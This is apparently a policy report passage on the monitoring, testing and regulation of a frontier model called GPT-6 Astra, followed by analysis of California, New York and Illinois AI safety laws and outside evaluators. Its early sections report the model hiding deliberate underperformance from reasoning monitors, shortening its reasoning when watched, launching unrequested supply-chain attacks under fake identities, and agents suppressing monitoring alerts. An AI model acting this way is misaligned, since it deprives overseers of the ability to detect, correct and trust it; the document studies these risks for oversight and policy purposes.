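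A fast agent can do a lot in thirty minutes, and staff may not keep to the limit. The California attorney general alleges that there was a two-hour delay in the escape of 20 September, a month after OpenAI described the limit.

When customers use Astra, the monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause a conversation if it finds something serious, but the agent may already have done damage by then. Some requests from software developers reach OpenAI without any link between them, and for these the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the agent.

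A deeper problem is that monitors rely partly on reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists this decline among the main facts about the release. Astra writes less while it works, and it can control what it writes. In one experiment, testers told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. When testers asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the right answer.

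This could undermine the danger ratings. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of the questions Sol failed on purpose, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if a model did this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A future model could then get a lower rating than it should, and therefore weaker safeguards.

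OpenAI has no evidence that Astra hides its abilities without being told to. But in another experiment, Astra cut its reasoning short just because testers mentioned that a monitor was reading it. Monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning do much better than those that see only its reasoning, and one caught every attack in that experiment. They are less useful when the model deliberately does a job badly, because deliberate and accidental poor work look the same.

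### Does the model stay within its instructions?

Because monitoring is imperfect, OpenAI treats the model's own behaviour as the main protection against harm that nobody asked for. Its tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. In one test, based on the July breach, OpenAI gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol attacked the target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. In another test, using ordinary office tasks, Sol tried to get around a warning or block in 64 per cent of runs, compared with 19 per cent for Astra.

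The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a much more worrying result when it tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. AISI put the model in a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so no real systems were at risk.

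Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, planting malicious code in software that other people use. It invented false identities and first made honest contributions to a project to win the trust of the people who ran it. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web. Astra, the newer model, behaved worse than Sol in these tests, whereas OpenAI had found the opposite. Some of the gap may reflect skill, because a weaker model will fail at some of the attacks it tries.

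AISI figures in the system card show that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Clear instructions therefore look like an easy and effective control, although many of the July agents had noticed the limits on their task and carried on anyway. Astra usually asked for permission before acting, but in 27 per cent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

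A serious objection to the test is that Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. A model that attacks only what it has identified as fake is much less worrying. AISI accepts the point and is running further experiments, but notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. The same doubt applies to good results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found very little misconduct by Astra, but the model mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo did not regard the low rate of misconduct as substantial evidence either way.

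### Security of the weights

All of these controls depend on OpenAI keeping the weights private. Someone who stole the weights could run Astra without the classifiers, identity checks or monitors, and could retrain it to stop refusing requests.

RAND, an American research institute, set out a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It grades a developer's security by the attackers that it could probably stop:

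- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

OpenAI does not give a RAND level for Astra's security. It says that it encrypts saved copies of the model, restricts which staff can reach them, limits outgoing traffic and has a programme to detect disloyal insiders. These measures are sensible, but listing them does not show whether they would stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's framework has a longer list for models rated High, including outside audits and approval by more than one person for important changes. Version 2 of the framework has no equivalent list for models rated Critical.

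OpenAI can fairly keep some of this secret, because a full description would help a thief. It could still show the details to a government auditor and publish the level the auditor confirmed.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. The decision would then be made before the dangerous model exists.

OpenAI already writes a similar document, the Safeguards Report, for each release. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. To argue that a model won't cause harm on its own, OpenAI can claim that it cannot act without help, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage.

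Such an argument has become hard to make for Astra. The model broke into a browser by itself over 41 hours, so nobody can claim that it needs help. AISI's results weaken the claim that it reliably follows instructions. The remaining grounds are monitoring, which OpenAI has found to be less dependable than before, and isolation, which has to be very good. OpenAI can isolate the model strictly during training, so a safety case may be easier to write for training than for release.

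A case written before training is also difficult because it has to predict what the model will be able to do, and developers are often wrong about that. It would have to set limits on the model's abilities, require tests during training, and commit the developer to stopping if the model exceeded those limits. If the model could hide its abilities in the tests, the commitment would be much less useful.

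Someone also has to be willing to reject a weak safety case. OpenAI's internal process can stop a release. According to Reuters, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But that was OpenAI's own decision, and a company that was short of money or had more faith in its monitors could have released the model despite the same results. Requiring a safety case would add little if the developer also judged it, which is why the proposals for licensed outside evaluators matter.

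### What a regulator could require and check

Some of these controls leave evidence that an inspector can examine, while others depend on the judgement of someone at the company or in government.

| Control | What an inspector could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Failure rates on secret test questions | Which requests are too dangerous to answer |
| Verified access | Whether false or stolen identities get through | Who deserves trust |
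| Isolation | Whether hired attackers, human or AI, can get out | How much access research needs |
| Monitoring | Share of work covered, and time from alert to pause | Whether a model could evade the monitor |
| Weight security | Confidential audit and attempted break-ins | Which attackers to prepare for |
| The model's own behaviour | Conduct in tests designed by outsiders | Whether it behaves the same way in real use |

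Isolation and monitoring look like the best candidates for a legal requirement. The rules would be simple to state, and a regulator could check compliance by inspecting network settings and logs. It could also plant a fake violation and time the response. Both controls apply before release, which is when the July breach happened.

A government can check whether a public chatbot refuses harmful requests without the developer's cooperation. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has covertly tested four public chatbots. A covert tester faces the same defences as a real attacker, but cannot tell which defence blocked a request and learns nothing about unreleased models.

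The danger rating is the hardest part for a government to take over from the developer. A law could require particular tests and set the score at which safeguards become compulsory, as OpenAI does for biology. That score is harder to choose for cyberattacks, because Astra scores at or near the maximum on some tests but fails most of the tasks on others. OpenAI also relied partly on experts watching Astra attack two real products. To repeat that, a regulator would need its own experts, access to the model before release, and a version that does not refuse.

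OpenAI also decides how much remaining risk to accept. Its framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must disclose the reduction publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions are reasonable for a company acting alone, but they let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. A legal minimum would prevent that for every company it covers, and the regulator could enforce it without deciding whether Astra is Critical.

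## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: laws that require disclosure

California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of frontier models to write and publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report the most serious accidents to the state. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

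Both laws replaced stricter versions. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and SB 53 passed in 2025 without it. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed it in 2026 and replaced it with one that copies long passages of SB 53 word for word.

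### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

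New York now uses the same definitions as California. Its act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters.

A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic description of it and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers have heavier duties. The main fines also apply only to them, so a small developer that failed to report an accident would not face those fines in either state.

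### The 10^26 threshold

Engineers usually estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" is another word for weights. For every token in the training data, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model, based on the correct answer. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

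Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 1.2 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13), just above the 10^26 threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and neither law would cover the model.

Compute is a crude measure, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that a company can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is harder for outsiders to verify, because leading developers often keep the size of their models and training data secret.

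The threshold also becomes a worse guide to danger as training grows more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. After one year, a developer could match the model above with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. After three years, it would need only 1.5 × 10^25. Neither law would treat these later models as frontier models, even though they would be just as capable.

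SB 53 counts some of the compute used after the initial training run, specifically for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run passes the threshold if reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10^25. But the law does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions, and a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one. It also does not mention compute that another model used to produce the training data, so a developer might stay below the threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers.

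In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further laws.

The revenue test is also meant to spare companies that could not easily afford the paperwork. New York's 2025 text had defined large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the switch to revenue narrowed the group with extra duties. But the test would miss a new company that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a model as capable as Astra while earning almost no revenue. The Open Legal Blog Archive notes that Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report shaped SB 53, had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's properties because they may miss important companies. California's legislature used one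 anyway, but only in addition to a compute test.

Changing these numbers in California requires a new act. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first report is due on 1 January 2027.

### What a developer has to publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects:

- how it uses national, international and industry standards
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
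- the safeguards it applies as a result
- how it reviews tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in house
- its use of outside assessors
- when it updates the framework
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how its management makes sure that staff follow the framework
- how it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

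Neither law sets a minimum standard for any of these. A developer with weak security for its model weights could meet the publication requirement by describing that security accurately.

California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The words "in detail" may let New York officials send back a vague framework, though a court might have to decide how much detail is enough.

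The developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn that a company has loosened its rules until a month later.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it may lawfully report that none were. A system card like the one OpenAI issued for Astra satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

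Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

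### Which accidents count

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

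A critical safety incident, which the developer has to report, is any of these:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

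The rule on stolen weights is the strangest of the four. If a foreign intelligence service copied Astra's weights, neither law would count the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt, even though the government most needs to hear of a theft immediately. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that also includes property damage, but that definition doesn't govern what developers report.

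The item on deception is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed, but it can be hard to tell whether it applies. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the complaint quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents were doing real work, not being tested, but OpenAI could still argue that they had not deceived anyone or that the episode showed no greater risk of mass casualties.

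New York had a better definition of a reportable incident but dropped it. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, reportable incidents under the 2025 text included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of any technical control. The incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July breach at Hugging Face would probably have qualified under that text, but it would not qualify under the version that takes effect in January, for the same reason it fell outside SB 53.

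The two states also differ on deadlines and enforcement.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
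| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General |

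New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's and better designed, because the period starts once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can put off "discovering" it while its lawyers debate what happened.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and most incidents count as critical only once somebody has been hurt. The rule would not clearly cover an AI agent that had broken into a hospital's systems but not yet harmed a patient.

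### Internal use and whistleblowers

Both laws partly cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the July breach. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. In New York, these summaries are due within 30 days after each quarter ends under current guidance, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

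These summaries are confidential and cover only the developer's own assessments. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to inspect a company or test a model if an assessment looks too optimistic.

SB 53 also protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see these reports every quarter, except any that accuse them.

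Under SB 53, if an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers few people. An engineer who maintains the software for training runs and notices AI agents leaving notes for each other may not count as responsible for safety, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

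### Enforcement

A fine of $1 million is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. It is still 400 times the $2,500 per violation that California's Attorney General is seeking from OpenAI under general consumer law, and several failures could bring several fines. New York's original text allowed up to $10 million for a first violation, according to Mondaq. (The EU's fines, which are much larger, come up in the section on the AI Act.)

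New York has created more institutions to carry out its law, though none has yet handled a real case. Its new office, called DIGIT, has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January. A developer that fails to file, or files false information, can face a further penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

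### SB 53's first year

The incident reports have so far given the public little useful information, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the emergency office's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. Nobody outside government can tell from official figures how many incidents developers reported, or whether OpenAI reported the agents that could switch off monitoring.

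Public information suggests that the definition of an incident is too narrow, because the summer's breaches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models all fell outside it.

The published documents are a stronger argument for disclosure. OpenAI's material on Astra includes several unflattering results and goes far beyond what the law requires. But it is hard to know how much credit SB 53 deserves, because leading companies were issuing reports of this kind before it passed.

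A company can also leave a lot of its framework vague. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework, but OpenAI adopted it without writing the standard for Critical models, which makes that part hard to enforce.

The main outside review is a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), *Trust but Verify*, which came out in November. *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a critical first step, but says the choices California still faces include how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says the state should ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, which SB 53 was supposed to achieve. One author has since gone to work for Anthropic and another for the California emergency office, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

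### Holding developers to their own standards

The central criticism of both laws is that they hold a developer only to standards it wrote itself. Suppose one company's framework promises that two outside organisations will test every model for 30 days before release, and another's promises to "consider external input where appropriate". If both release a model with no outside testing, only the first has broken its framework and can be fined. Specific promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to remove numbers and dates from their frameworks.

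A framework also reflects how much risk its developer is willing to accept. OpenAI's framework allows the company, under some conditions, to reduce its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. If it did so, it would still be complying with SB 53.

Defenders reply that the laws were designed to start with what companies know. Ziosi and colleagues argue that because frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, these companies should design safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government verifies their claims and collects material for later rules. A legislature that had tried to write detailed standards in 2025 would have made mistakes. For example, it might have named a public hacking benchmark on which Astra now scores 100 per cent.

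The laws also add little work for large developers, which were already writing frameworks and system cards. New York copied so much of California's text that one set of documents will mostly satisfy both laws. Companies could once drop a promise quietly, but now they must keep it until they publish a change and explain it.

The argument from cost is convincing. The argument from evidence is weaker because it depends on the evidence being reported, and SB 53 did not require even the July breach to be reported. "Trust but verify" also involves little verification when the state can read a developer's summaries but can't examine the model. Both faults can be corrected within the basic design. Vague promises are a harder problem to fix because they result from letting the developer choose the standard.

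### California's proposed baseline standards

On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations it prepared with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies. Developers would have to meet these standards throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reported that the standards would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards, so California would not have to write everything itself.

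A common minimum would give companies much less to gain from vague promises. A company could still promise more than the state required, but it could not reduce its legal exposure by promising almost nothing.

Officials would then have to decide what to put in the standards, a decision that SB 53 avoided. Requirements about conduct, such as monitoring during training, will probably last longer than requirements about test scores, because a pass mark on a benchmark might be outdated within one generation of models. Companies might also treat the minimum as all they need to do, and the regulator would have to keep raising it.

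The recommendations would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, a day less than New York allows. The expansion matters more than the shorter deadline, because no deadline applies to an event outside the law's definition of an incident. A useful definition would include stolen weights, unauthorised access to outside systems and failures of containment, even if no one was hurt. CalMatters also reported that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

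It is less clear how many companies the standards would reach. The governor's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Covering every developer could burden a small firm whose software sorts invoices, while covering only today's large frontier developers would miss a well-funded newcomer and any dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. One sensible compromise would keep the compute threshold as a first filter and let the state add any model that does well on tests of dangerous capabilities, regardless of who made it or what it cost to train. Smaller developers would then need to run at least some of those tests.

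Under the plan, licensed outside organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get enough access to the models to run the tests, and give regulators the unredacted results. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that members could introduce bills from 7 December and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation.

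## Licensed outside evaluators in California and Illinois

In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on outside evaluators, the organisations that check a developer's models, safeguards or paperwork. From 2028 Illinois will require every large frontier developer to pay for an annual independent audit. California's law sets rules for evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire one.

California's legislators had tried to go further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists several failed attempts, including an early version of SB 53 that would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had objected that AI auditors had no common standards and no professional body to hold them to account. The two laws that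 Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, try to fill those gaps first.

### California's voluntary scheme

SB 813 lets California license outside evaluators of AI systems as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how evaluators apply for the title and how they can lose it. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency then considers whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, have expert staff and are independent of the companies they check.

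Developers don't have to take part in this framework. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the bill's author, describes it as voluntary. SB 813 gives an IVO no right of access, so if a developer hires one, their contract determines what the IVO may see. The IVO must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to tell them what it found in any developer's model.

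The first version of the bill gave developers a reason to have their models certified. If someone sued over an injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators removed this presumption. A court may now treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. The presumption would have created plenty of business for evaluators, but it would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient one.

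AB 1405 covers a narrower kind of work, audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public registry before selling these audits in California, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications and a description of its procedures, but does not have to pass a test of competence. The state publishes this information with a statement that it does not endorse any auditor.

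The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or audit a system it helped to build. It can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Its report has to list any gaps in its access or evidence, which should make a superficial audit easier to recognise. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to pass it to the state.

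If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the violation. Accounting firms can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

Newsom has since ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported.

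### Illinois' annual audit

Illinois is the only state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, otherwise follows California's SB 53 closely and uses the same definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois does not license auditors, so the main safeguard on quality is that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in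 the other.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may forbid copying or note-taking. The act does not mention access to models, so an auditor who wanted to run one would have to argue that it counts as "materials".

That may not come up often, because the auditor's task is to check whether the developer published a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. The auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is any good. An auditor could examine the logs to find out whether staff had kept a promise to pause suspicious work within 30 minutes, but would have little to check if the framework were vague.

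Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it on the same grounds as its published documents, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more of the findings than the public does.

An unfavourable audit carries no penalty of its own, but it can give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its framework. That can lead to a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The same fines apply to a developer that skips the audit. The audit provisions don't let the auditor or the state delay a release.

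Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with the pace of AI development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after first warning the public about it, and an auditor who visited in January would have found no sign of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

### What California proposed in November

The recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would turn California's voluntary scheme into a compulsory one that goes well beyond Illinois'.

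| | California's laws | Illinois' law | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an evaluator? | No | Yes, every year | Yes, with ongoing assessment |
| Who approves the evaluator? | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | Nobody | The state, with a licence it can revoke |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer | The developer pays, and the state might choose |
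| What does the evaluator check against? | Its own methods, or state law | The developer's framework and the act's disclosure rules | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Who reads the findings? | The developer | The public and the state, with redactions | The state, without redactions |
| What can follow a failure? | No set consequence | Fines | Court-ordered limits on further development |

The last row comes from Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan and wants it to go further. He says developers would have to prove that they were complying, and if one couldn't, a court could stop it from developing a model further until it did. That is much closer to a safety case than to an ordinary audit, where the auditor has to find the fault.

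Ongoing assessment would also have given an evaluator a fair chance of noticing the warning signs of May and June. But it would cost far more than an annual visit, because a qualified person would have to be at each company most of the time.

Unredacted reports would let officials judge the evidence for themselves, but hackers could steal them from state offices. A thorough report on Astra would describe which attacks work on its safeguards, and perhaps where OpenAI's security is weakest. California would need to protect these files about as well as the companies do, which few state agencies have had to do before.

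### When the audited company pays

Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July breach, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

California and Illinois both forbid developers to make an evaluator's fee depend on the result. The pressure Saurous described remains, because an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to word its findings gently. Reliance on the developer for access may be a bigger problem than money. METR and Redwood took no payment for their work on the July breach, but they could do it only because OpenAI gave them access.

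Other industries have had the same difficulty for decades. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services in 2000. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after it emerged that it had hidden large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work.

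Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, mostly earn their fees from the bond's issuer. An issuer that expects a poor rating from one agency can try another. The federal commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees were only part of the reason, since the agencies had also relied on models that did not predict a nationwide fall in house prices.

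The experience of auditors suggests that it is tolerable for a company to pay for its own audit if the managers under scrutiny don't choose the auditor and somebody else checks the auditor's work. California's laws do some of this. AB 1405 stops auditors from auditing their own work, and SB 813 allows the state to revoke an IVO's title for a conflict of interest. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version bars people only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. The longer ban was the better rule, because the field is small and an AI company may be the best-paying employer an evaluator will ever deal with.

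Under a stronger remedy in the November proposals, state officials would consider assigning evaluators to developers. Good evidence for this comes from pollution control. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

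The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that assignment alone would have worked. The repeat measurements were probably important, and they are harder to arrange for AI. A second inspector can put another probe in a chimney, but a second AI evaluator needs access to the same model with the same safeguards, and perhaps weeks of work. Assignment would also make little difference if only one or two organisations could do the evaluations.

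In June 2026 Anthropic proposed instead that governments pay evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. It also wanted evaluators to be free to publish criticisms, including of how the developer had treated them, as long as they kept confidential information secret. This freedom would cost very little and would ease the soft pressure on evaluators, because a developer that punished an honest one would risk the public finding out.

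### The theory of regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield developed the theory that best explains this kind of scheme. She is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and was one of four outside experts who advised on the November report. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that officials know too little to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public.

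They propose that a government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, though it could choose which. Competition would give the regulators a reason to invest in better tests and cheaper ways to comply. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short of those outcomes.

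The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised an earlier version of SB 813 in similar terms, calling it "market-based". But the law that passed is barely market-based, because it does not require developers to buy evaluations and sets no outcomes that an evaluator's clients must reach. The November proposals would create demand for evaluations and set the outcomes.

The theory depends most on the government being able to tell good regulators from bad ones. It can do this where failures are common. If a private regulator oversaw driverless taxis, officials could compare its clients' crashes per million miles with those of other regulators' clients. But the number of catastrophes should be zero every year under careful and careless regulators alike, until one happens. In the meantime, the careless regulator will win customers because it is cheaper.

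A government would have to judge evaluators by something that happens more often. It could count near misses among their clients, repeat a sample of their tests, or secretly plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. Each of these needs skilled officials, so a government that uses a regulatory market would still have to hire its own experts, though it might need fewer of them.

### What a clean test result establishes

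Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times on tasks where it might do something dangerous, and it never does. The model could still do so later. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. When *p* is 1 per cent, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent.

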